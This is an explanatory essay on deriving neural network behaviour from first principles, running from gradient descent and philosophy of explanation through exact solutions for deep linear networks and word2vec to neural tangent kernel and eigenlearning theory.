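# Can Neural Network Behaviour Be Explained from First Principles?

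## What it would mean to explain a network from first principles

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Nearly all the programs that now translate text, generate pictures or hold a conversation are neural networks. Their makers choose a general form for the function, collect examples of what it should do, and let an automatic procedure adjust the numbers until the function does well on the examples. The resulting network often works better than anyone can explain, and researchers learn most of what they know about it by experimenting on it. In a smaller body of work, researchers try to derive what a network will do from its general form, the examples and the procedure.

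### The ingredients

A network's adjustable numbers are its *weights*. Mathematicians write θ for all the weights together and f(x; θ) for the network's output on an input x. The network computes that output in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The results are the inputs to the next layer. The number of neurons in a layer is its *width*, and the arrangement of neurons and layers is the network's *architecture*.

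Training needs a dataset of inputs paired with the outputs they should produce, and a *loss* L(θ), a number that measures how badly the network does on those data. It then repeats one update:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L, the gradient, is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. The learning rate η sets the step size. Moving the weights against their slopes lowers the loss, at least when the step is small, and repeating this is called *gradient descent*. *Backpropagation* computes all the slopes, working backwards from the loss one layer at a time. In practice the weights start at random values and each update uses only a small batch of examples.

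A model with a single weight is enough to show one update in full. The model multiplies its input by w, so f(x; w) = wx, and the dataset holds one example, in which the input is 2 and the output should be 6. Take half the squared error as the loss, L(w) = ½(2w − 6)², and start at w = 1. The model outputs 2, which is 4 too low, and the loss is 8. The slope of the loss is 2(2w − 6), which is −8 at w = 1. With η = 0.1, the update gives w = 1 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss has dropped to 2.88. A second update gives w = 2.28, and a third gives w = 2.568.

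Subtracting the ideal value 3 from both sides of the update shows that every step multiplies the distance from 3 by 1 − 4η, which is 0.6 here. So after t steps, w = 3 − 2(0.6)ᵗ. This is a *closed form*, a formula that gives the answer without running the training.

For a large language model, which goes through essentially the same procedure with hundreds of billions of weights and trillions of fragments of text, nobody has such a formula. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that the architecture, data, objective and learning rule are all explicit, and that an experimenter can record every weight, slope and loss during training. Scientists must infer the governing equations of many other complex systems from observation, whereas people who train networks wrote the equations themselves. On their account, the obstacle is the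 complexity of training. The change in each weight depends nonlinearly on the other weights, and this dependence shifts with settings such as the learning rate. The data are a separate difficulty, because we can read any training example but have no simple mathematical description of a large body of text or photographs.

The blogger Gyges makes much the same division in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* People understand the training procedure, because otherwise they could not write the code for it. But gradient descent is a search, and knowing the problem and the search method is not the same as knowing the solution it finds. The builders of networks therefore have to reverse-engineer their own work, whereas people normally reverse-engineer machines that someone else built and kept secret. Gyges also suspects that this may get worse, because the only correct explanation of a large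 system with no waste in it might be the entire system. Simon and colleagues, who make the disputed claim that a physics-like theory of training is on its way, would reply that a theory need not cover every detail and should aim for coarse, aggregate quantities. That approach has succeeded in at least one well-known case in physics.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Robert Boyle found by measurement that if a fixed amount of gas stays at one temperature, its pressure times its volume stays constant, so halving the volume doubles the pressure. People can use this law without knowing why it holds.

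The corresponding knowledge about networks is *characterisation*, a reliable description of what trained networks do, based on measuring them rather than deriving why they do it. In a prominent example, the final loss within a family of similar networks falls as a power law in the size of the network, the amount of data and the amount of computation, so each relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Engineers use these lines to plan expensive training runs. Yet Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no framework can robustly predict the slopes from the dataset and the architecture across realistic settings. They take some comfort from history, since the laws of Boyle, Kepler, Snell and Ohm were all measured regularities before they had deeper explanations.

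The explanation of Boyle's law starts from molecules. If a molecule of mass m flies back and forth in a cubic box of side ℓ, approaching one wall at speed v, it strikes that wall once every 2ℓ/v seconds and transfers momentum 2mv each time, so the average force is mv²/ℓ. Dividing the total force from N such molecules by the area of the wall, ℓ², gives the pressure P = Nm⟨v²⟩/V, where V = ℓ³ is the volume and the angle brackets denote an average over the molecules. Therefore PV = Nm⟨v²⟩. The temperature fixes ⟨v²⟩, so at constant temperature PV stays the same when the volume changes, which is Boyle's law. The derivation uses no pressure measurements, but it assumes that the molecules take up no room and do not attract each other. In a dense gas both assumptions are false, and the law fails.

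A *first-principles explanation* of a network is likewise a derivation of the network's behaviour from its architecture, data, objective and learning rule, with nothing measured from the trained network. The closed form for the one-weight model is a very small example. The derivation need not be rigorous. Much of the work on larger networks consists of *heuristic arguments*, calculations that rest on plausible but unproved assumptions, such as treating two quantities as independent when they may not quite be. Physicists do this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes how the usual statistical treatment of a gas starts with general assumptions about how molecular speeds are distributed and what forces act in collisions, then derives results from them.

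A good deal of the mathematics of training is neither measurement nor explanation in this sense. Optimisation theory, the study of procedures for minimising functions, supplies a reason to expect gradient descent to make progress. If the step is small enough, the loss falls by roughly η times the sum of the squared slopes. In the one-weight example that estimate is 0.1 × 64 = 6.4, against an actual fall of 5.12, the difference being due to the slope flattening out along the way. But the argument works for any smooth function, network or not, and it gives no information about where the progress leads. (Real networks also often train well with steps larger than the standard guarantees cover.)

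Adding one more weight makes the gap visible. Let f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the only training example be the input (1, 2) with target 5. The weights (1, 2) fit it perfectly, as do (5, 0) and every other pair for which w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. But on the input (1, 0), which was not in the training data, the weights (1, 2) give an output of 1 and the weights (5, 0) give 5. A proof that gradient descent will drive the loss to zero holds in both cases, so it does not show whether the model will *generalise*, that is, perform well on examples that were not in the training data.

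To work out which weights training will reach without running it, we have to look at the update. The gradient in this model is always a multiple of the input (1, 2). If the weights start at (0, 0), every step moves them along that direction, and the only perfect fit on that line is (1, 2). If they start at (4, 0), the same reasoning gives final weights of (4.2, 0.4), and the output on the new input is 4.2.

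Useful rules of thumb about training can share the limitation of the optimisation proofs. Simon and colleagues discuss the rule that doubling both the batch size and the learning rate, while halving the number of updates, leaves the path of the weights nearly unchanged. Theorists can explain mathematically why this works, and the rule saves practitioners a great deal of tuning. But a person could apply it correctly without knowing what the trained network had learned.

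### What philosophers ask of an explanation

Philosophers of science have long tried to say what separates an explanation from an accurate description. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, a bird guide can describe a species accurately without explaining anything of interest to biologists. Carl Hempel, whose work from the 1940s onward shaped the modern debate, held that an explanation is a sound deduction that needs at least one law of nature as a premise. For example, one can deduce where Mars will be next year from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities. The deduction shows why one should expect Mars to be there.

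This demand is surprisingly easy to meet for neural networks. The update rule serves as the law, and the dataset and starting weights serve as the initial conditions. A computer that runs the training deduces the final weights from these premises, step by step and without error. If deduction were enough for an explanation, we would already have one for every training run.

The encyclopedia's discussion of gases helps show what a full record of training leaves out. Nobody can trace the 6 × 10²³ molecules in a sample of gas through all their collisions, but even a complete record would omit the important fact that an enormous number of other trajectories would have led to the same final pressure. Similarly, one cannot tell from a full log of a training run which of its billions of details mattered, or whether a different random start would have produced a network that behaves the same way.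 Running the training and inspecting the result also means measuring the trained network, and a first-principles explanation has to work without such measurements.

Hempel's account also counts some deductions from effect to cause as explanations. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and this seems to explain the shadow. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow and the angle of the sun, but this does not explain why the pole has that height. The same problem arises in the one-weight model. If training ended at w = 3 and the input was 2, we can deduce that the target was 6, but the weight does not explain why the target was 6.

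Such examples persuaded many philosophers that explanations have to cite causes. Some philosophers of biology and neuroscience went further and asked for a mechanism, meaning the parts of a system, what each part does and how they are organised. Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* collects models that predict well without explaining, such as Ptolemy's epicycles, which give the positions of the planets, and Balmer's formula, λ = 3645.6 × n²/(n² − 4), which gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. A person can apply Balmer's formula without knowing why hydrogen emits those wavelengths.

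Craver's main example is the model that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 of the electrical pulse that travels along a squid's nerve fibre. They derived its equations partly from established laws of physics and chemistry, and it reproduced electrical features of many kinds of neuron in many species. Yet they insisted that they had not explained the pulse, because the model relied on channels in the cell membrane opening and closing, and they could not say how the channels did this. A model can therefore contain a lot of established physics and still leave a crucial step unexplained, and the same could be true of a theory of neural networks.

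Craver's standard fits *mechanistic interpretability*, the effort to find the parts and algorithms inside a trained network that produce its behaviour. Gyges cites work suggesting that language models add numbers by representing them as positions on a circle or helix and rotating. If that is right, it explains how the network adds, but not why training produced this representation, which the researchers found by examining finished weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) recounts the philosopher Wesley Salmon's distinction between explaining a thing by tracing its causal history and explaining it by describing its inner workings. First-principles explanations of networks mostly trace causal history, and they are compatible with explanations of inner workings.

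Perhaps the most useful requirement here comes from Woodward (1997), who argues that an explanation should let us answer a range of "what if things had been different" questions. With Coulomb's law, we can calculate the electric field around a long straight charged wire, and also what the field would be if we bent the wire into a loop or flattened it into a sheet. The explanation leaves out the wire's colour because repainting the wire would not change the field. On this view, an explanation is deeper when it lets us answer more of these questions. Newton's law of gravitation is deeper than Galileo's law of falling bodies because we can use it to work out how things would fall if the earth were heavier.

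Most generalisations hold only over some range of changes. The force in a spring grows in proportion to the stretch, as Hooke's law describes, until the spring is stretched too far. The one-weight model has a similar limit, and its formula shows that the limit is η = 0.5. If η is raised from 0.1 to 0.6, the factor 1 − 4η becomes −1.4, so each update overshoots the target by more than the last and the weight diverges. A researcher who had only measured training runs at η = 0.1 would have a good description of them, with the error shrinking by 40 per cent at every step, but no reason to suspect that a larger η could make the weight diverge.

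### Building as a test

A harsher test, more common in engineering than in philosophy, is that people who claim to understand a thing should be able to build it. Taken at face value, this test is far too easy for neural networks, because gradient descent lets people build them every day. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes a group of networks that researchers trained in 2021 to forecast the weather over the whole globe. The networks' forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a state-of-the-art model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, although almost no scientific knowledge about weather had gone into building them. If training a good forecaster doesn't prove that someone understands the weather, training a good language model hardly proves that they understand how a network handles language.

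The test becomes demanding again if gradient descent is not allowed. Someone who understands what training puts into the weights should be able to put it there another way. They could calculate the weights directly from the data, as in 6 ÷ 2 = 3 for the one-weight model, or write them by hand from an understanding of the task. Researchers have tried both on much harder problems.

Relying too heavily on the test would be a mistake, though. Astronomers explain stars without building any, and building something that produces a behaviour doesn't always explain how another system produces it. Craver mentions a Tinkertoy machine that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody thinks its gears explain how people play. Similarly, a network built by hand might match a trained one on every input but work quite differently inside. It would then be what Craver calls a how-possibly model, which shows one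 way the behaviour could be produced, and someone would still have to check whether the trained network produces it that way.

### Four questions for any claimed explanation

Between them these accounts suggest what to ask when somebody claims to have explained a network's behaviour.

1. What goes in? Ideally only the architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule. Usually there are simplifications as well, such as layers of unlimited width or data with conveniently simple statistics, and much depends on how far these are from the networks people use.

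2. What does the derivation predict, and how accurately? It might be the final weights, a curve of the loss over time, a single number, or only a tendency. A precise prediction about a minor quantity can be worth less than a rough one about something that matters, but it is easier to refute.

3. Did anybody measure something from the trained network and feed it back in? One fitted constant does not make a theory worthless. It does move the result some way towards Balmer's formula, and the constant itself then needs explaining.

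4. Where does it break? Simon and colleagues include this among their seven requirements for a theory of training, which they think should be explicit about what it cannot describe. They expect their own programme to fail for many small or handcrafted networks and regard that as an acceptable price for a simple account of the large ones.

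## Deep linear networks and word vectors, where training can be solved exactly

The one-weight model was easy to solve because the slope of its loss changes in a straight line with the weight. This stops being true as soon as a second weight multiplies the output of the first, so that f(x) = bax. That is the smallest *deep linear network*, a network with several layers and no nonlinear function between them. In general, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the network as a whole computes

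f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x

Multiplying the matrices together gives a single matrix, so the extra layers do not let the network represent anything that one layer could not, but they do change the training. Suppose the ideal value of ba is 3. The weights (1, 3) and (−1, −3) both give this value, but the point halfway between them is (0, 0), where the output is always zero. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is also zero there, so gradient descent would never leave that point, even though the loss is far from its minimum. The network's output is linear in its input but nonlinear in its weights. For this reason, *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), a paper on feature learning, recommends such networks as a tractable way to study how depth alone affects learning.

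The review chapter *Neural networks* (2023) describes the gold standard for understanding deep learning as an exact formula for training and generalisation error over time, for any depth and any data. Theorists have come close to such a formula for linear networks with a squared-error loss.

### Learning one pattern at a time

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2014) worked from the matrix of correlations between the inputs and the target outputs. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix operation, splits this matrix into *modes*. Each mode pairs a pattern of inputs with a pattern of outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two are correlated.

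A simple dataset might have two examples, in which the input (1, 0) should give (2, 1) and the input (0, 1) should give (1, 2). Its correlation matrix, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), has two modes. The mode of strength 3 responds equally to both inputs and raises both outputs together, so it represents what the examples have in common. The mode of strength 1 raises the first output and lowers the second for the first input, and does the opposite for the second input, so it represents how the examples differ.

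Two assumptions let us follow each mode separately. The first is that the inputs are *whitened*, meaning that they are uncorrelated with each other and vary equally, as they do here. Otherwise the correlations among the inputs enter the equations and mix the modes. The second is that the starting weights are already aligned with the modes, which gives each mode its own route through the hidden layer, with one weight a on the way in and another weight b on the way out. If the steps are also small enough to treat time as continuous, a limit called gradient flow, the matrix equations for a network with two weight matrices break up into a pair of equations for each mode:

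τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

The learning rate sets the time constant τ. Write u = ab for the strength the network has given the mode so far. If a and b start equal they stay equal, and the product rule gives

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The factor s − u is the remaining error. The factor u appears because the slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so a mode that the network has barely begun to learn also grows slowly. From a small start u₀ the strength first rises exponentially and then levels off at s, along an S-shaped curve:

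u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ))

The network has half learned the mode when t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1). With τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, this happens at t = ln(2999)/6 ≈ 1.33 for the mode with s = 3, and at t = ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45 for the mode with s = 1. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached only 0.014.

The loss therefore falls in steps. The strong mode passes 90 per cent of its final strength at about t = 1.70, the weak mode doesn't pass 10 per cent until about t = 2.35, and the loss hardly changes in between. At t = 2 the network outputs roughly (1.50, 1.45) for the first input and (1.45, 1.50) for the second, so it has learned what the two examples share but little about how they differ.

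Depth causes this order. A single layer trained on the same data obeys τ du/dt = s − u, so every mode is half learned at about t = 0.69, whatever its strength. With L matrices in series, the equation becomes τ du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L)(s − u), so early growth depends on a power of u that rises towards 2 as L increases. The small starting value also matters, because if u₀ were 0.5, the weak mode would be half learned before training began. Simon and colleagues list other factors that strengthen the preference for strong modes, including noisier mini-batches and an explicit penalty on large weights. They also mention the hypothesis that this preference may help generalisation because strong modes tend to be signal and weak ones noise.

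Saxe and colleagues compared their curves with simulations, including one of a network that used the nonlinear function tanh, and found similar behaviour, with long plateaus followed by rapid drops in the loss. The tanh result is a bit less surprising given that tanh(z) is close to z when z is small, and a network with small starting weights begins in that range. But the data were artificial, and whitened inputs are rare in practice, so it is reasonable to doubt that the results apply to networks people use.

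### From toy data to Wikipedia

The program word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, is mathematically a linear network with two layers. It gives every word in a vocabulary a vector, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. When two words occur near each other in a large training text, training raises the inner product z of their vectors (the sum of the products of matching entries) by reducing the loss log(1 + e^(−z)). For two words drawn at random, it lowers z by reducing log(1 + e^z). Arithmetic on the finished vectors can complete analogies, such as king − man + woman giving a vector near queen, although the loss contains nothing about analogies.

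Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg worked out in 2014 where its loss is lowest. Let Pᵢⱼ be the frequency with which words i and j occur near each other, and PᵢPⱼ the frequency we would expect if words fell at random. The average loss for the pair is

Pᵢⱼ log(1 + e^(−z)) + PᵢPⱼ log(1 + e^z)

and its slope is zero when z = log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ). A pair that occurs together four times as often as chance should have z ≈ 1.39, and a pair that occurs together exactly as often as chance should have z = 0. The ideal vectors would thus factorise a whole table of these numbers, which linguists call pointwise mutual information, or PMI.

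But vectors of a practical size can't reproduce the table. With 10,000 words, the table has 100 million entries, while vectors of length 200 contain only 2 million numbers in total. As Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Levy and Goldberg's result leaves open which compressed version of the table training finds. It is not the version with the smallest squared error, since vectors computed that way solve only 8.4 per cent of a standard set of analogies, against 68.0 per cent for word2vec. The least-squares fit uses most of its limited capacity on pairs of words that almost never appear together, because the logarithm for those pairs approaches minus infinity.

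Karkada and colleagues approximated the loss instead of its minimum. When z is small, log(1 + e^(−z)) is close to log 2 − z/2 + z²/8. With this replacement, the best inner product for a pair becomes

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This is 1.2 for the pair that occurs together four times as often as chance would predict, not far from 1.39. It is −2 for a pair that never occurs together, so rare pairs can no longer dominate.

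Their second approximation weights the word pairs so that each counts equally. This resembles word2vec's practice of skipping many occurrences of very common words, and it turns the loss into the plain squared difference between M* and the table of inner products. Equal weighting matters a great deal because the problem is NP-hard with arbitrary weights, meaning that no known efficient method works in every case. They also gave each word one vector instead of word2vec's two, and assumed tiny starting weights and gradient flow over the whole corpus.

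The resulting equation is the same as that of Saxe and colleagues, apart from the unit of time. If M* has a mode of strength λ, the squared size of the vectors along that mode follows an S-shaped curve from its starting value u₀ to λ, in a time of about (1/λ) ln(λ/u₀). Vectors with 200 components take up the 200 strongest modes, strongest first, and then have no room for more. The theory doesn't require the vectors to start aligned, because tiny random vectors rotate into alignment before they have grown noticeably. The argument for this last step is heuristic because it drops terms that become small, but Karkada and colleagues conjecture that a rigorous version exists.

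### How well the word vectors match

The test used 2 billion words of English Wikipedia. The prediction needs only word counts and training settings. For the simplified loss, the growth of the modes matched the predicted curves in both shape and scale, although the experiment used mini-batches, ordinary step sizes and larger starting weights than the theory assumes. Ordinary word2vec went through similar stages, with some mixing between modes. In both, the strongest mode corresponds to personal names such as Jones, Scott and Frank, presumably because Wikipedia has so many biographies. The second corresponds to government and the third to geography. By about the hundredth mode, the words have no obvious theme.

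The table compares five sets of vectors. The similarity score is the rank correlation between the vectors' inner products and human judgements of how alike two words are, on the WordSim353 test. "Positive PMI" is the PMI table with its negative entries set to zero.

| Vectors | Analogies solved | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, trained | 68.0% | 0.698 |
| Simplified loss, trained | 65.1% | 0.682 |
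| M* factorised directly | 66.3% | 0.683 |
| Positive PMI factorised directly | 50.6% | 0.690 |
| PMI factorised directly | 8.4% | 0.221 |

The method in the third row uses no gradient descent. A computer counts words, fills in M* and extracts its modes. This took about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card, whereas the trained vectors in the table took twelve hours. The method meets the demanding version of the building test, though it scores 1.7 percentage points lower than word2vec.

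The similarity scores support the theory less, because positive PMI does about as well on them. The comparison also used a word2vec setting that gives random pairs less weight than its creators recommend for large corpora, and the 10,000-word vocabulary covered only about half of the analogy pairs. I don't expect either point to overturn a gap as large as 66 to 8 per cent, but the theory could agree somewhat less closely with word2vec as people normally run it.

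The theory explains less about why analogies work. Karkada and colleagues computed differences such as went − going for many verbs and found that a few strong modes contain most of what these differences share, while many weaker modes add noise. As the model learns more modes, the shared part stands out more from the noise at first, but later the noise grows relative to it. This account is more a description than an explanation. They observed the pattern in groups of about thirty word pairs and fitted one parameter of the noise by hand.

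### Circles, timelines and maps

Even when M* gives the right vectors, its modes usually have to be computed numerically, which doesn't explain why they have the form they do. In one family of cases, the modes can be worked out by hand. Experimenters had noticed that large language models represent months as vectors arranged in a circle and historical years as vectors along a rippled curve, and that a linear formula can recover a city's latitude and longitude from its vector. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives all three findings from a symmetry in the text. For example, how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year.

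An example with four seasons shows why this gives a circle. Suppose the entry in M* is 1 for a season with itself, 0.3 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the first row is (1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3), and each later row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. Multiplying this table by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives the same pattern times 0.9, so that pattern is a mode of strength 0.9. So is (0, 1, 0, −1). The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) is a mode of strength 0.5, and the constant pattern can't separate the seasons because it has the same value for all of them. If we use the two modes of strength 0.9 as coordinates, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), up to an overall scale. These points are evenly spaced around a circle, in the right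 order. The two modes that give the circle are stronger than the alternating one whenever neighbouring seasons occur together more often than opposite ones.

With twelve months the modes are sines and cosines, and the strongest pair goes round once a year. In Wikipedia, the entries of M* fall off roughly exponentially with distance, as e^(−Δx/σ). If the year runs from x = −1 to x = 1, the nth wave then has a size proportional to

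aₙ = √(2σ/(1 + σ²kₙ²)), with kₙ = πn

Slow waves are therefore larger than fast ones. A plot of the two largest coordinates shows a circle, and the faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. A timeline of years has two ends, so its waves do not fit a whole number of cycles and the curve stays open. The constant σ must be measured from the text, not from the network, so the result still meets the definition of a first-principles explanation.

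The same theory predicts how well a linear formula can recover a year from the r largest waves. The squared error should shrink roughly as 1/r, and word vectors trained on Wikipedia followed this for the years 1900 to 2020. To test a language model, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues fed short prompts to Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion weights, and plotted its internal vectors beside the predicted shapes. The plots look alike, but this is weaker evidence than matching a predicted number. The researchers chose two constants by eye for a map of the American states, but they report that the predicted pattern barely depends on them.

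Some of the failures are easy to understand. "May" sits in the wrong place among the word vectors because it is also a verb, so the computed circle excludes it. The years of the two world wars put kinks in the timeline because Wikipedia contains so much text about them. Gemma splits numbers into digits and gives similar vectors to years with the same final digits. The theory also usually gets the absolute size of the waves wrong, though it gets their relative sizes and frequencies about right. It assumes that M* has no modes of negative strength, but the real table has roughly as many negative modes as positive ones.

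Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues posed a more serious challenge to the explanation by resetting all the entries that pair one month with another to the value for pure chance. The circle should have disappeared if those entries alone produced it, but vectors of length 1,000 still formed a circle with the months in the right order. The explanation therefore had to include the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs near "December" more than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so the season affects how a great many words are used. The seasonal modes grow stronger with the number of such words, and the experiment altered only 144 of 625 million entries. The months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the year, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

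*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics to other symmetries, with steps around a cycle as a special case.

### Where linearity runs out

A deep linear network cannot learn to multiply two numbers. For example, the training inputs could be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with the product of the two numbers as the target. These inputs are whitened, but neither number correlates with the target on its own, so the correlation matrix is zero and there are no modes to learn. The network can do no better than output zero every time, whereas a small nonlinear network can fit all four examples. Similarly, a symmetric table of word co-occurrences cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", because both contain the same pairs of words at the same distances.

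With nonlinear functions between the layers, the matrices no longer multiply into a single matrix, and the modes generally stop evolving separately. *Make Haste Slowly* makes progress with ReLU networks, which replace negative sums with zero, by treating them as assemblies of linear modules and solving the modules. According to Simon and colleagues, there are now many solvable models that are nonlinear in both the data and the weights, but each captures only part of the behaviour and no common framework has emerged.

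The choice of loss affects training even without nonlinear layers. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the closed-form solution to a simplified model of next-word prediction with a squared-error loss, but language models normally train with cross-entropy. In one of its experiments, reweighting the squared error made the network learn all the modes at the same time. Networks therefore learn strong patterns first only under particular conditions, though nonlinear networks often show a similar preference for simple functions.

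Given all this, it is surprising that a theory of word counts predicts anything about Gemma. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn the statistics of word pairs before more complicated ones, so the circle may be an early structure on which later learning builds. They also found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the months form a better and better circle as the vectors pass through Gemma's layers. Their theory cannot explain how context improves the circle, because a word2vec vector is the same in every sentence.

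## Networks of unlimited width

Theorists can simplify the mathematics by assuming that every layer has infinitely many neurons. Unlike the solution for deep linear networks, this approach allows nonlinear functions.

Taking the width to infinity simplifies a network, much as taking the number of molecules to infinity simplifies a gas. The molecules in the earlier derivation of Boyle's law strike the wall at irregular moments, so the pressure fluctuates. If the N molecules are independent, the relative size of the fluctuations shrinks as 1/√N. With 100 molecules the fluctuations are about 10 per cent, and with 10²⁰ they are about one part in ten billion. In the limit the pressure is an exact number, which we can calculate from the distribution of molecular speeds. Simon and colleagues point out that physicists derive the ideal gas law in this limit, yet it accurately describes real gases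 in finite containers. Theorists of wide networks similarly hope that a network with thousands of neurons in each layer behaves much like one with infinitely many. This hypothesis could hold for some behaviours and fail for others.

### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose the weights start at θ₀ and training moves them only a little. To first order, the output is then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

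Here ∇f lists the slope of the output, rather than the loss, with respect to each weight. This *linearised* network is linear in its weights but still nonlinear in its input, which is the reverse of a deep linear network.

Let the loss be half the squared error, summed over training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). One step of gradient descent changes the weights by −η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ). Taking the dot product of this change with ∇f(x) gives the change in the output on any input x:

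Δf(x) = −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

K is a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced it under that name. According to the equation, correcting an error on one training example also changes the output on every other input, in proportion to that input's similarity to the example.

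If K stays fixed, the total change in f(x) over the whole of training is a weighted sum of the similarities K(x, xᵢ), and the requirement to fit every example determines the weighting. For a network that starts with zero output, the result is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y

where k(x) lists the similarities between x and the training inputs, K⁻¹ is the inverse of the table of similarities among the training inputs, and y lists the targets. Statisticians know this closed form as kernel regression.

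We can check it on the earlier model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose only training example was (1, 2) with target 5. The slopes of f are the inputs, so K is the dot product. The training input has similarity 5 with itself and 1 with the new input (1, 0). If the weights start at (4, 0), the output is 4 on both inputs. Training must raise the output on (1, 2) by 1, so it raises the output on (1, 0) by 1/5, to 4.2. This agrees with the earlier calculation.

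In that model K can't change. In most networks the slopes depend on the weights, so K changes as the weights move, but Jacot and colleagues proved that the change vanishes as the width goes to infinity. A network with one hidden layer of n neurons shows why:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢφ(wᵢ·x)

The weights aᵢ and wᵢ start as independent random numbers of typical size 1, and φ is the nonlinear function. A sum of n independent terms with random signs grows as √n, so the factor 1/√n keeps the starting output at a steady size. (Engineers usually get the same effect by making the starting weights smaller.) Every slope contains a factor of 1/√n, so every product of two slopes contains 1/n, and K is an average over neurons. Like the pressure of a gas, it settles to a definite value as n grows. If φ is the ReLU function and the two inputs have length 1 and are at an angle γ to each other, that value is

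K = [sin γ + 2(π − γ)cos γ] / 2π

The neural tangent kernel measures how much training a network on one input changes its output on another. For a ReLU network with one infinitely wide hidden layer, and inputs of equal length, the kernel depends only on the angle between the two inputs. Scaled to be 1 for identical inputs, it is 0.47 at 60 degrees, 0.16 at a right angle and 0 for opposite inputs. So if the network starts with zero output and learns to output 1 on a single training input, it will output 0.47 on an input 60 degrees away.

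Training moves each weight by about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. The factor 1/√n in front of the sum reduces each neuron's effect on the output to about 0.0001, but 10,000 such effects in the same direction add up to 1. The output can therefore change enough to fit the data while the individual neurons and K barely change.

The proof covers networks of any depth, but it takes the layer widths to infinity one at a time and assumes a smooth φ, which excludes ReLU. Jacot and colleagues still used ReLU in their experiments. In networks of depth 4, K grew visibly over 200 training steps at width 500 and hardly changed at width 10,000. They also trained networks on four points on a circle from ten random initializations, and even at width 50 the spread of the final outputs was close to the theoretical spread.

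### Predicting the test error

Kernel regression gives the trained network's output for one particular dataset. To predict how well the network generalises, we need the average error over many possible datasets. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, derive a simple formula for it. A kernel has modes, as the correlation matrices in deep linear networks did. Each mode is a function of the input with a strength λᵢ. After training on n examples, kernel regression recovers on average a fraction

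Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

of any part of the target that lies along mode i. If training fits the examples exactly, these fractions add up to n, and this condition determines κ. The kernel therefore has a fixed budget of one unit per training example, and making it better at one pattern must make it worse at others. For noiseless data in which the target contains an amount vᵢ of mode i, the average squared test error is

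E = n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) × Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ²

Take a kernel with ten modes of strength 9 and a hundred of strength 1/9, and train on 19 examples. Then κ = 1, because 10 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.1 = 19, and the factor in front is 19/9.9, or about 1.92. If the target is one of the strong modes, the test error is 0.02, where a model that always answers zero would score 1. If the target is one of the weak modes, the error is 1.55, so the trained model does worse than one that always answers zero. (The factor in front also explains double descent, a peak in test error at certain dataset sizes.)

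The budget is an exact theorem, but the error formula rests on a heuristic argument that replaces the kernel's features with random Gaussian ones that have the same averages and correlations. Simon, Dickens and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data and on pairs of classes from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Their networks had four hidden layers of 500 ReLU neurons. The measured errors lay close to the predicted curves as the number of examples varied. In one experiment the agreement remained good down to a width of 20, even though the theory assumes unlimited width.

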